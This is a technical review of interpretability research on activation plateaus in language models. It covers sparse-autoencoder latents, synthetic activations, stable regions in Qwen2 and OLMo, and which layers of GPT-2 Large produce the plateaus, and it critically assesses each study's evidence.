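Lindsey's experiment on a four-layer transformer had already suggested that removing a latent is especially harmful. Setting a latent of strength f and direction d to zero changes the activation by −f·d, while doubling it changes the activation by +f·d, so the two changes have equal length and opposite directions. Giglemiani and colleagues report that in this experiment, removing a latent harmed the model's performance significantly more than doubling it did. Dampening latents affected the output almost as strongly as removing them.

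Lee and Heimersheim thought their difference directions had a strong effect because those directions also weaken features that are active in the base. Thresholds of the kind Hänni and colleagues proposed would make removing an active feature matter more than strengthening it. Their rounding function maps feature strengths of 1 and 2 both to 1, so doubling a feature from 1 to 2 has no effect, whereas removing it changes the output from 1 to 0. But this asymmetry is weak evidence for thresholds, because deleting information the model needs for its next prediction could easily do more harm than exaggerating it, whatever the mechanism.

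For the same reason, strong effects from removing SAE latents do not establish that they are the model's own features. Removing an invented piece of the activation would also delete information the model uses. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim asked whether Lindsey's test would meet his challenge to distinguish real features from invented ones.

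Lee and Heimersheim avoided this problem by adding latents. For each token, they picked a random latent that was inactive in the surrounding text but active on some other text, and moved the activation along the latent's direction. Latents from every SAE they tested changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Latents from some SAEs also changed it more than random mixtures did, while latents from others changed it less.

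Latent directions changed the output more in sparser SAEs, meaning those with a lower L0 (the average number of latents active on a token). Lee saw generally the same pattern for latents that were already active in the text.

Lee suggested that directions from sparser SAEs may just be better aligned with the directions along which activations vary most, which is a simpler explanation than sparser SAEs coming closer to the features GPT-2 uses. Training an SAE to use only a few latents per token would tend to favor latents along these high-variance directions, because they account for most of the reconstruction error. Random mixtures already have a large effect because they lie mostly along high-variance directions, so a latent that lies even more fully along them could have a larger effect without being a feature.

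If GPT-2 suppresses small activity in each feature separately, and SAE latents match its features, a single latent should have more effect than a mixture of hundreds. This was true for some SAEs but not others, so the comparison gives only limited support to the claim that SAE latents have special influence.

### End-to-end SAEs

Lee and Heimersheim expected the strongest effects from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. A standard SAE, which they call local, minimises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many latents. An end-to-end SAE keeps the penalty but passes the reconstruction through the remaining layers of the frozen model, and replaces the squared distance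 with the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.

Such an SAE could reach the right predictions through computations that the model does not normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version, which they call end-to-end plus downstream, to also keep the activations in all later layers close to their original values.

At the input to GPT-2 small's seventh layer, both end-to-end versions needed far fewer active latents than a local SAE for similar performance. The local SAE, with an average of 69.4 active latents, raised the model's loss by 0.145 when its reconstructions replaced the activations. The end-to-end SAE raised the loss by 0.144 with an average of 27.5, and the end-to-end plus downstream SAE raised it by 0.125 with 36.8. Since so few of their latents preserve so much of the model's performance, those latents ought to affect its output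 strongly.

Lee and Heimersheim found the opposite when they moved activations along the latent directions of three SAEs (local, end-to-end, and end-to-end plus downstream), each with about 30 active latents. The end-to-end latents had the least effect. Local latents had more effect than end-to-end plus downstream latents when the perturbations were short, but the gap shrank as the perturbations grew longer. They cautioned that matching SAEs by L0, the number of active latents, may be unfair because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance at the same L0.

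Their proposed explanation is that end-to-end directions are more isotropic, meaning that they spread more evenly through the 768 dimensions and so extend further into parts of the space that matter less to the output. They based this on Braun and colleagues' measurements of the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average similarity was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the end-to-end SAE, and only 0.04 higher than in the end-to-end plus downstream SAE. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a dictionary with low similarity between neighbours contains fewer near-duplicates, but its directions could still all lie in the part of the space where real activations vary most. Comparing the directions with the covariance of real activations would test the explanation directly.

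The reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs fit the explanation better. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the error of a local SAE to greater lengths, the average KL divergence followed roughly the same curve as for random mixtures. For both end-to-end types, the divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Training helps to produce this plateau-like shape, because an end-to-end SAE may place its reconstruction far from the original activation as long as the predictions hardly change. This favours errors in directions to which the output is insensitive. Lee suspected that end-to-end SAEs achieve their low KL divergence by exploiting space outside the range of typical activations, which would be "potentially the opposite of what we aim for in SAE features". It was unclear how far this applied to the end-to-end plus downstream version.

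End-to-end latents may also have had a weak effect because the experiment moved the activation the same distance along every latent's direction, even though latents differ in how strongly they activate on real text. Training an end-to-end SAE does not penalise reconstruction errors at the SAE's own layer, so its latents need not stay at the scale of the original activations. If they normally activate more strongly than local latents, a push of 20 units could be large for a local latent but small for an end-to-end one. A fairer test would scale each push to the latent's usual strength and combine it with the other latents that are normally active alongside it.

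## Where the jump falls, and activations built from sparse-autoencoder features

Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along one SAE latent at a time. Later in September 2024, Giglemiani and colleagues built entire activations from SAE latents and tested whether GPT-2 small responds to them as it does to real ones. The test depends on how soon the output jumps, so they also measured where the jump occurs as an activation moves toward real and random targets.

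### The position of the jump

They ran 1,000 ten-token prompts from OpenWebText and, like Heimersheim and Mendel, changed the last token's vector at the input to the second layer. From each base activation they moved toward a real activation from another prompt and, separately, toward a random one. They used 32,000 real activations to estimate the mean and covariance for the random ones. Each path took 100 steps and covered 50 units, about 10 units more than the average distance to either kind of target.

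On average, the L2 distance after the last layer rose fastest at step 41.1 (20.6 units) toward real targets and at step 52.5 (26.2 units) toward random ones. Both directions subtract the base activation, which is the problem Lee and Heimersheim had identified, so these figures are for replacing the base activation with another rather than adding features to it.

The jump positions had a standard deviation of about 10 steps for both kinds of target. Giglemiani and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Here it was 0.45, so at some step the share of paths that had already jumped was 45 percentage points higher for real targets than for random ones. Guessing a single path's kind of target from its jump position,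 with the best possible cutoff, would give the right answer only about 72% of the time.

The jump's position hardly depends on the method used to locate it. Giglemiani and colleagues also drew a straight line from the origin to each point on the curve and divided the area under that line by the area under the curve up to the same point. A linear response gives a ratio of 1 everywhere, while a flat stretch followed by a jump gives the highest ratio near the top of the jump. This method put the jump at steps 41.9 and 52.7. Most curves had the expected shape, but the method also revealed some that rise quickly at first and then level off, so they have no plateau to measure.

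### Fixed and relative steps

With steps of 1% of the path, the steepest point comes 52% of the way to real targets and 65% of the way to random ones. The KS statistic rises to 0.62. Most jumps toward real targets fall between 30% and 70% of the way. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 treats the vector as a noisy copy of the base activation before that range and of the target after it.

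Fixed steps obscure this pattern because targets differ in distance. A jump halfway along the path comes at step 30 if the target is 30 units away, and at step 50 if it is 50 units away. Relative steps remove that variation and reduce the standard deviation toward real targets to 7.4 steps, compared with 10.5 toward random ones. Giglemiani and colleagues describe the jumps toward real targets as more tightly clustered in fixed steps too, but the standard deviations there are 10.4 and 10.2, so the clustering appears only in relative steps.

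Fixed steps measure how large a disturbance the model tolerates, and relative steps measure how much of the base activation can be missing before the output changes. The two measures agree for real and random targets because both kinds are about 40 units away, so 52% of the distance is about 21 units and 65% is 26. They can disagree for targets at unusual distances, which matters for synthetic activations.

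The average of 52% is not very informative, because it should be close to 50% whatever the mechanism. The experiment picks both ends of each path at random, and the path from A to B is the path from B to A in reverse. Apart from the influence of the earlier tokens, a jump at 40% in one direction should therefore be a jump at about 60% in the other. It is more informative that so few jumps fall near either end. The symmetry between directions does not apply when the target is random, because only one end of the path is a real activation. The later jump on those paths, at 65%, fits the July finding that real base activations have plateaus and random ones do not.

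### A slope instead of a flat stretch

Before the jump, L2 distance rises slowly and in a straight line. On average, this rise lasts until step 24 (30% of the path) toward real targets and step 30 (36%) toward random ones.

Some of this slope is to be expected, because a perturbation δ stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it:

F(A + δ) − F(A) = δ + (changes in what the later blocks add).

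If a perturbation 12 units long did not change what the later blocks add to the residual stream, the final vector would still be 12 units from the original. So the L2 curve would be completely flat only if the later blocks removed the perturbation. Distances between activations grow with depth, so a perturbation that passes through unchanged becomes small relative to those distances.

The blocks must also respond to small perturbations. If these perturbations only passed through unchanged, every curve would have the same slope of one unit of distance per unit of perturbation, but the measured slopes vary.

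This counts against the strictest form of error correction, in which later layers round small feature activity to exactly zero. A response proportional to the perturbation looks more like damping, although many features crossing separate thresholds at different points could also add up to a roughly proportional response. The claim that the output barely changes needs rewording for late-layer vectors, which change slowly and steadily at first and much faster later.

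### The step shape of KL divergence

Giglemiani and colleagues also perturbed the vector just before the unembedding, where no attention or MLP blocks remain to correct the change. The KL divergence curve was still step-like. They concluded that the step shape may come from using KL divergence as the measure, or from the softmax.

To see how this can happen, suppose a model has only two possible tokens. The first starts with a lead of 4 in the logits, which gives it a probability of 98%, and this lead shrinks steadily until the second is ahead by 4.

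| Share of the path | Lead of the first token | KL divergence | Share of final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0.07 | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 75% | −2 | 2.00 | 52% |
| 100% | −4 | 3.86 | 100% |

The logits change at a constant rate, yet the KL divergence stays nearly flat for the first quarter of the path.

A flat KL curve still correctly shows that the model's predictions change little over that stretch, but it is poor evidence that the layers suppress anything. Heimersheim and Mendel's 40° of nearly constant KL divergence is therefore a finding about predictions. Evidence of suppression has to come from the L2 curves and from comparisons between real and random activations.

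The jump also comes several percentage points later when measured by KL divergence instead of L2 distance, with the steepest point at 56% of the path toward real targets and 72% toward random ones. Giglemiani and colleagues take this as a sign that the output probabilities are more robust than the last layer's activations, but KL divergence would cause some delay by itself, as the two-token example illustrates. They also describe the KL jumps as more localised than the L2 jumps, although the standard deviation toward real targets is larger for KL divergence (9.1 against 7.4).

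### Building an activation from SAE latents

Heimersheim and Mendel had proposed synthetic activations in July as a test of SAEs. They reasoned that if SAE latents are the features GPT-2 uses, shuffling the latents in a real activation should produce another vector with a plateau around it. Heimersheim took the idea to LASR Labs, a research programme in London, where Giglemiani and colleagues ran the test.

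They used an SAE from Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). Its dictionary has about 25,000 latents, 83% of which are ever active at this layer. An average of about 15 latents are active per token, and the SAE explains 98.4% of the variance in the activations.

All the recipes for synthetic activations keep the strengths of the latents in a real activation but replace their directions. The simplest picks the new latents at random. A sparsity-matched recipe replaces each active latent with one of the ten latents closest to it in sparsity, meaning how often a latent is active across the dataset.

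The structured recipe also copies some of the geometry. Giglemiani and colleagues examined 2,000 real activations and found about 21 active latents in those that the SAE reconstructed well. The strongest latent supplied about 49% of the total strength on average, and the next only about 10%. The active latents also pointed in related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29. The structured recipe therefore starts from the strongest latent:

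1. Find the strongest latent in the base activation and list the 100 live latents closest to it in sparsity.
2. From this list, take the latent whose cosine similarity with the original strongest latent is closest to 0.42 (the average for real activations without the SAE's constant vector), and give it the same strength.
3. For each remaining active latent, measure its cosine similarity with the original strongest latent. Choose a replacement that has the same similarity with the new strongest latent, and keep the strength.
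4. Add up the new directions at these strengths, together with the constant vector.

For example, if a weaker latent in the real activation has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the strongest latent, its replacement must also have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the new strongest latent. The recipe does not depend on what any latent means.

### Synthetic activations as targets

Giglemiani and colleagues first moved real activations toward the synthetic ones in fixed steps. The jump came at step 43.5 on average for structured targets, close to the 41.1 for real targets. The KS statistic between the distributions of jump steps for synthetic and real targets was 0.11 for structured activations, 0.28 for sparsity-matched ones, and 0.45 for ordinary random ones. The researchers concluded that a "bag of SAE latents" without internal structure does not reproduce a real activation, and that the relationships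 between latents matter.

Their appendix repeats the comparison in relative steps, which weakens this conclusion. The table below gives the results for all the recipes, from a run whose fixed-step figures differ slightly from those above. The last column is a rough estimate of the distance to the target, calculated by dividing the average number of units travelled at the jump by the average share of the path covered by then.

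| Target | Steepest step, fixed | KS, fixed | Steepest point, relative | KS, relative | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 52% | 0 | 40 |
| Random activation | 52.5 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.62 | 40 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.19 | 46 |
| Sparsity-matched | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.27 | 44 |
| Structured | 43.5 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.22 | 39 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.17 | 46 |

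The estimate gives 40 units for real and random targets, which matches the measured average. It also suggests why the structured recipe did so well in fixed steps. Its targets were about as far away as real ones, while the other synthetic targets were farther away and so produced later jumps. The similar distance comes mostly from the 0.42 rule, which fixes the angle of the strongest latent. That latent makes up about half of the total strength, so its angle largely determines the distance. Without the rule, the activations did worse in fixed steps but best of all in relative steps.

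Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that distance explains part of the gap between structured and sparsity-matched activations. They also claim that both recipes outperform random latents in relative steps, but their figures contradict this. Random latents have a KS statistic of 0.19, against 0.22 for structured activations and 0.27 for sparsity-matched ones. With 1,000 perturbations of each type, the difference between 0.19 and 0.22 could easily be chance, but the figures give no sign that matching sparsity helps.

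The best remaining evidence that angles matter comes from the point where the initial straight line ends. In relative steps, the KS statistic for this point is 0.17 for structured activations and 0.37 for sparsity-matched ones, and distance does not explain the structured activations' clear advantage. The area-based check gives almost no difference (0.21 against 0.22), and KL divergence gives a small one (0.26 against 0.32).

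The target test does support a more modest claim, that the SAE's directions capture something about real activations beyond their mean and covariance. In relative steps, every combination of latents came much closer to real activations than the random vectors did, even though the random vectors match that mean and covariance.

That something need not be the features that later layers compute with. Only one layer has run at this point, so the vector probably still depends heavily on the last token. If the strongest latent mostly identifies that token, replacing the latent would be much like replacing the token, and the path would resemble a path toward another text's activation. The experiment did not test this explanation.

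### Synthetic activations as starting points

Giglemiani and colleagues then used synthetic activations as bases and moved them toward random activations, 1,000 times for each type. They recorded the first step at which the L2 distance after the last layer passed 20. Real activations stayed below this threshold longest. Structured activations behaved much like random ones, and sparsity-matched activations passed the threshold even sooner. None of the synthetic types had a plateau comparable to a real activation's.

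So the structured recipe nearly passes as a target in fixed steps but fails as a base. A target only has to disrupt the processing of the activation it replaces, while a base has to produce processing that withstands disruption. The failure as a base matters more for error correction, because the July prediction was that rearranged latents would have their own plateaus.

The threshold leaves some doubt about what is missing. A base can pass it early because its jump comes early or because its initial slope is steep, and a perturbation that simply passed through the residual stream would reach a distance of 20 at step 40. Context could also matter, because a real activation fits the nine tokens before it in its own prompt, while a synthetic one fits no particular text. Patching in real activations from other prompts as bases would show how much of the difference comes from that mismatch.

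Errors in the SAE's reconstructions do not explain this result. Giglemiani and colleagues passed real target activations through the SAE and interpolated toward the reconstructions. The jump came at step 41.5 on average, compared with 41.1 for the original activations, with a KS statistic of 0.02. In relative steps, it came slightly later for the reconstructions, at 53.3% compared with 51.6%. They also found plateaus around reconstructed activations. A reconstruction is a constant vector plus a sum of latents, so such a sum can have a plateau if it contains the right latents at the right strengths.

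This is less of an endorsement of SAE latents than it may seem. The SAE leaves 1.6% of the variance unexplained. The mean squared distance between two independent activations is twice the variance, so with activations about 40 units apart, the typical reconstruction error is roughly

√(0.016 × 40² / 2) ≈ 3.6 units.

The straight stretch before the jump is 12 to 15 units long, so a typical reconstruction lies well inside the plateau of the original activation. Any method whose reconstructions were equally close to the original should pass the same check, whether or not its directions were features of the model.

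The negative result does not count strongly against SAEs either, because the recipes are crude. An activation with 21 latents has 210 pairs of latents, and the structured recipe controls the angles of only the 20 pairs that include the strongest latent. Giglemiani and colleagues report that the similarities among latents in their synthetic activations do not closely match those in real activations. They also did not try to reproduce which latents tend to occur together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE latents are independent of one another, but that a small fraction form clusters whose members occur together more often than chance. A recipe that ignores these clusters can produce combinations of latents that no text would produce.

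The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and it changes activations at the last position of short prompts. In Bloom's SAEs, the average number of active latents rises from about 15 at this layer to 71 at the tenth, so rules built around one dominant latent may not work deeper in the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later tested SAE directions singly and in pairs in a larger model, without assembling a whole activation.

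A trained generator could replace the hand-made rules. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion residual-stream activations. These models turn random noise into samples step by step. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, they compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, where lower means more similar. Their largest generator scored 0.53, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real activations.

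The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. The matched random activations in the plateau experiments would score almost perfectly on it, even though they have no plateaus. Using generated activations as bases would therefore be a stricter test of whether the generator has learned the structure that the later layers respond to.

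## Prompt pairs, model size and training in Qwen2 and OLMo

The earlier plateau experiments all used GPT-2 small. In September 2024, Janiak and colleagues ran the interpolation on five newer models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, three from Alibaba's Qwen2 family and two from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. They asked whether the jumps depend on how similar the two prompts are, how large the model is and how long it was trained.

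Their term for the flat areas, "stable regions", implies more than "plateau" does, because a region extends in many directions and can contain the activations of several prompts, which all lead to similar outputs. The study gives good evidence for plateaus in these models but weaker evidence for regions shared by several prompts.

*Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes its experiments as preliminary. It is not an independent replication, because five of its six authors had also worked on the synthetic activations in GPT-2.

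### Six hand-written pairs

Janiak and colleagues patch the last token's vector after the first layer and read the residual stream after the last layer, before the unembedding. If A and B are the activations from the two prompts, the patched vector is A + α(B − A). The output distance d(α) is the L2 distance between the final vector in the patched run and the final vector in a normal run on the first prompt. Because the path removes A as it adds B, the results describe replacing one activation with another, as in most of the GPT-2 experiments.

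The first experiments used six pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. The prompts in each pair differ only in the last token, so at α = 1 the output is exactly what the second prompt produces. One of the three dissimilar pairs is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The model's top prediction is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Along the path between their activations, the relative distance d(α)/d(1) is flat at first, rises sharply, and is flat again near the second prompt.

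The difference between the logits of the top two predictions follows a similar curve. Giglemiani and colleagues had shown that KL divergence can produce a step shape even when no layers remain to suppress anything. A logit difference does not pass through the softmax, so the softmax cannot create this jump.

The relative distance rises in a nearly straight line for all three similar pairs, one of which is "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share a region.

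Similarity between prompts here depends more on the next word than on meaning. One pair classed as dissimilar ends in "to call her" and "to call him", which are close in meaning. But "her" can introduce another noun, and the model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

### What a straight curve can mean

Interpolating between two activations in the same stable region should give a straight curve. In GPT-2 small, the late-layer distance rises gently before the jump. A path that doesn't cross a boundary has only this gentle rise, and dividing by the small endpoint distance d(1) stretches it to cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

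A model with no stable regions would give the same curve. The invented numbers below show why, using three possible responses along a path from A to B. In the first, the jump takes up a tenth of the path.

| Case | Raw distance at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Relative distance at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in different regions | 2.5, 50, 97.5, 100 | 0.025, 0.5, 0.975, 1 |
| A and B in the same region | 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
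| No regions, steady response | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

Janiak and colleagues interpret straight curves as a sign of a shared region when the prompts are similar, and as a sign that no regions exist yet when the model is untrained. One could distinguish these cases by the raw value of d(1), but their plots of the six pairs show only relative distances.

The vectors for "mist" and "dust" may also be close together after one layer. If so, a straight curve between them is unsurprising, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, whether or not it has plateaus elsewhere. The two activations would still belong to one region, but only in the weak sense that any two neighbouring points do. Comparing ‖B − A‖ for the similar and dissimilar pairs would show how much distance matters.

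The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs also weakened in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest in a footnote that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, "mist" and "dust" might share a region in the smallest model and have separate ones in the largest. This is plausible, but then either a straight curve or a jump would fit the theory for a similar pair. A more testable prediction would be that the endpoint distance for similar pairs grows, relative to dissimilar pairs, as models get larger.

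### The role of the last token

Janiak and colleagues also sorted pairs of unrelated book excerpts by their maximum slope in Qwen2-0.5B. The maximum slope is 1 when the curve is a straight line. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs above 10 had different ones.

They present this as quantitative evidence that stable regions follow semantic similarity. But the excerpts with nearly straight curves often share little besides the last token. One example pairs "Neither boy spoke. If one moved, the" with a fragment of a play that ends "No more; the".

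A simpler explanation comes from the method itself. After one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so two vectors for "the" should be close together. The patched run also keeps the first prompt's earlier tokens, so later layers can still use that context. Replacing one "the" with another should therefore change the output little, even when the two passages are very different.

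The sharp pairs also raise doubts about whether meaning distinguishes them from the other pairs. In 13 of the 20 examples that Janiak and colleagues print, one of the two excerpts ends in a line break. A model must account for a line break, but the break is as much a matter of layout as of meaning. A more cautious conclusion is that jumps tend to occur when the patch replaces the last token with one that calls for a different continuation.

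### A thousand pairs in five models

To compare models, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a dataset of English books. They expected most language models to have seen such books in training. OLMo probably had, since its training data came from a collection of 2.7 trillion tokens that includes about 5 billion from Project Gutenberg (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, *OLMo*, 2024).

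In both families, the median curve became sharper and the median of the maximum slopes rose as the models got larger. Janiak and colleagues plot these medians with the 25th and 75th percentiles but do not give their values in the text.

With 50 values of α, neighbouring points are about 0.02 apart, so at a slope of 10 the output covers about a fifth of its endpoint distance in one step. If it covered the whole distance in one step, the measured slope would be 49, and the method could not distinguish that jump from a more abrupt one.

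Number of parameters is not the only difference between the models, however. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, and Groeneveld and colleagues give these details:

| Model | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 12 trillion |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 28 | 7 trillion |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 7 trillion |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | at least 2 trillion |
| OLMo-7B | 32 | at least 2 trillion |

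OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) later found sharper plateaus in GPT-2 Large when more layers separated the patch from the readout. Depth could therefore account for some or all of the difference between the two OLMo models.

Qwen2 offers a better test because its 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers and trained on the same amount of text. Any sharpening from the 1.5B to the 7B model must therefore have another cause, such as the larger model's greater width. The smallest Qwen2 model has the least sharp curves even though it trained on more text than the other two, so a shortage of training text doesn't explain its result. However, the extra text came from a less strictly filtered dataset, and Yang and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve performance.

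### From random weights to a trained model

The OLMo team released hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Janiak and colleagues used them to repeat the measurement from random initialisation onward. The curves of the untrained models were close to linear. They grew sharper during training, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between model sizes, because only the weights change while the architecture, including the number of layers, stays the same. It also counts against the idea that a transformer's architecture produces plateaus regardless of what the model has learned.

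The untrained model is a fairly weak control, though. If its blocks add little to what is already in the residual stream, a perturbation passes through almost unchanged, and that alone makes the curve straight. A stronger control would be the trained model with its weights shuffled, which keeps their magnitudes the same.

The result also does not settle the disagreement between Chan and Heimersheim. Chan expected plateaus because a trained model behaves correctly despite small variations in its input. But a model that learns to correct interference between features would also develop plateaus during training.

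A median curve can sharpen for several reasons. The model may develop new regions, so that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them. Existing boundaries may become steeper. Jumps that used to occur at many different values of α may also move closer together, though that would not affect the median of the maximum slopes. Janiak and colleagues used two-dimensional slices to see whether existing boundaries become steeper.

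### Slices through three activations

Each slice is a flat plane through three real activations A, B and C, taken after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues construct the points in it as

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

where P is the point closest to C on the line through A and B. Changing α moves X parallel to that line, and changing β moves it at a right angle. Both run from −0.25 to 1.25, so the slice includes the triangle between the three activations and some of the space around it.

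For each point X, they run the model on each of the three prompts with X patched in. In each run they measure how far the output is from that prompt's normal output and divide by the largest such distance in the slice. These three numbers determine the point's colour. Red is strong where the first prompt's output stays close to normal, and green and blue work the same way for the second and third prompts.

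Before training, the colours in the OLMo-7B slice blend into one another, as they would if outputs changed steadily with distance. In the slices at 50 billion, 251 billion, 796 billion and 2.75 trillion training tokens, areas of solid colour emerge and the transitions between them become narrower. This supports the view that individual boundaries sharpen during training, at least between these three activations.

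Heimersheim and Mendel had made a similar plot for GPT-2 small in July but normalised its KL divergence incorrectly. The new slices are better evidence because they use L2 distance and show one model throughout training. But they are easy to overinterpret. A plane is a tiny part of OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so the apparent size of an area in the slice is weak evidence of its full extent. The colours measure only similarity to the three reference outputs, so two areas whose outputs are unlike all three would both look dark, even if those outputs were very different from each other.

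### Stable regions and polytopes

Researchers had already divided activation space into regions in another way. Each ReLU neuron splits the space into a part where it outputs zero and a part where it is on. The boundaries of all the neurons cut the space into many small cells called polytopes. No neuron switches on or off within a polytope, so a network made only of ReLU neurons computes a single linear function plus a constant there.

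*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) identifies each polytope by a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on and off. Comparing the lists for two activations gives the number of neurons that are on for one and off for the other.

This description applies only loosely to Qwen2 and OLMo. Their MLP blocks use SwiGLU units, which multiply one linear function of the input by a smooth gate computed from another. The gate has no hard threshold, and even if it had one, the unit's output would be quadratic in the input when the gate is on. The sign of the gate can still roughly indicate whether a unit is on or off.

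Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differs between the start and end of a path. They typically found hundreds or thousands, out of 4,864. They call this count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries, because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switches and then switches back. The output usually seems to jump only once along a path, so they conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes.

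That conclusion is probably right, but the count does not establish it because it does not show where the gates switch. The last layer's gates respond to a vector that has already passed through almost the whole model. This vector probably changes little on the plateau and a lot at the jump, so most of those gates may switch during the jump. The boundaries would then lie mainly between stable regions, and each region might contain few of them. Counting switches at every step in an early layer, where the vector moves more evenly, would be more informative. Shinkle and Heimersheim later counted switches step by step in GPT-2 Large and found a moderate rise in their density at the jump.

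Training also affects the two kinds of region differently. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained small ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the polytopes along straight lines through the input space. At random initialisation, the number of polytopes along a line was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying close to its starting value throughout. The jumps in OLMo, by contrast, appear only with training.

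Janiak and colleagues also say that polytopes, unlike stable regions, do not correspond to semantic distinctions. This is fair for single polytopes but too strong for groups of them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found that polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and that the difference grew toward the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern. They suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar linear functions. A stable region could be such a group, surrounded by an unusually dense band of boundaries.

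### Other layers and model families

Nearly all of these results come from patching activations after the first layer. Janiak and colleagues write that preliminary results suggest the same effects in later layers, and they include a check at layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, about a quarter of the way through the model. One intermediate layer in one model is too little to show how sharpness depends on depth. Shinkle and Heimersheim later studied that question systematically.

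Janiak and colleagues also report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They mention this in a single sentence in their discussion of future work. They give no curves or slopes, and they don't say which versions or sizes they tried or what they saw in Gemma instead. The earlier experiments in GPT-2 small support the claim about GPT, but for the other families the sentence is little more than a report of informal tests.

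Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception does not hold for every Gemma model. Their results might differ from the earlier test because they used rotations and a slightly earlier readout layer, or because the earlier test used another version of Gemma.

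## Which layers and components produce the plateau in GPT-2 Large

The experiments so far measure only the combined effect of everything between the patch and the readout, so they do not show which layers or components cause the plateaus. In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim investigated this in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They found that plateaus build up gradually over many layers and depend on the MLP blocks.

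### The path and the prompts

The two prompts in each pair differ only in the last token, as in "The house was big" and "The house was in". Shinkle and Heimersheim record the last token's vector early in the model for both prompts and patch in points between the two vectors. Because the earlier tokens match, the path ends exactly at the second prompt's normal output.

The path rotates the direction at a constant rate while the norm changes in a straight line:

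A(t) = ((1 − t)‖A‖ + t‖B‖) · u(t)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and u(t) is the unit vector that has turned through a fraction t of the angle between A and B. Unlike Heimersheim and Mendel's 2024 rotations, this path ends at B. Halfway along a straight line between two equally long vectors 60° apart, the interpolated vector would be 13% shorter than either endpoint. Shinkle and Heimersheim rotate the direction to avoid such unusually short vectors. Like the straight path, the rotation removes the base activation as it adds the target.

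The ratio r measures the response using the distances to both prompts' outputs, and runs from 0 at the first output to 1 at the second. The interpolation path itself does not create a plateau in r. For two equally long vectors 60° apart, r computed on the patched vector is about 0.25 a quarter of the way along the path.

Some pairs of activations produce a curve that stays flat, rises suddenly and flattens again, while others produce a fairly straight one. Shinkle and Heimersheim show examples of both but concentrate on the pairs with plateaus. The straight pairs are a useful check because anything that explains the sudden rise should be missing from them.

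### How many layers, and which ones

They first kept the patch in place and measured the ratio after every later layer. The curve changed gradually, with each layer flattening the plateaus and sharpening the jump between them. If a single layer caused the switch between the two prompts, the curve would have been straight before that layer and steep after it. The result also suggests that, at least along these paths, additional layers mainly sharpen an existing boundary instead of dividing the space into more regions.

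They then kept the readout after the last layer and varied the layer they patched. Patching earlier made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. In an early-patched run, most points on the path have already moved close to one end or the other by the 20th layer. Patching at the 20th layer instead spaces the points evenly again and leaves fewer layers to separate them.

Neither result shows whether the plateau depends on the number of layers between the patch and the readout or on their position, because moving the readout later adds only late layers and moving the patch later removes only early ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore moved the patch and readout together, keeping the number of layers between them fixed, and repeated this for different numbers of layers.

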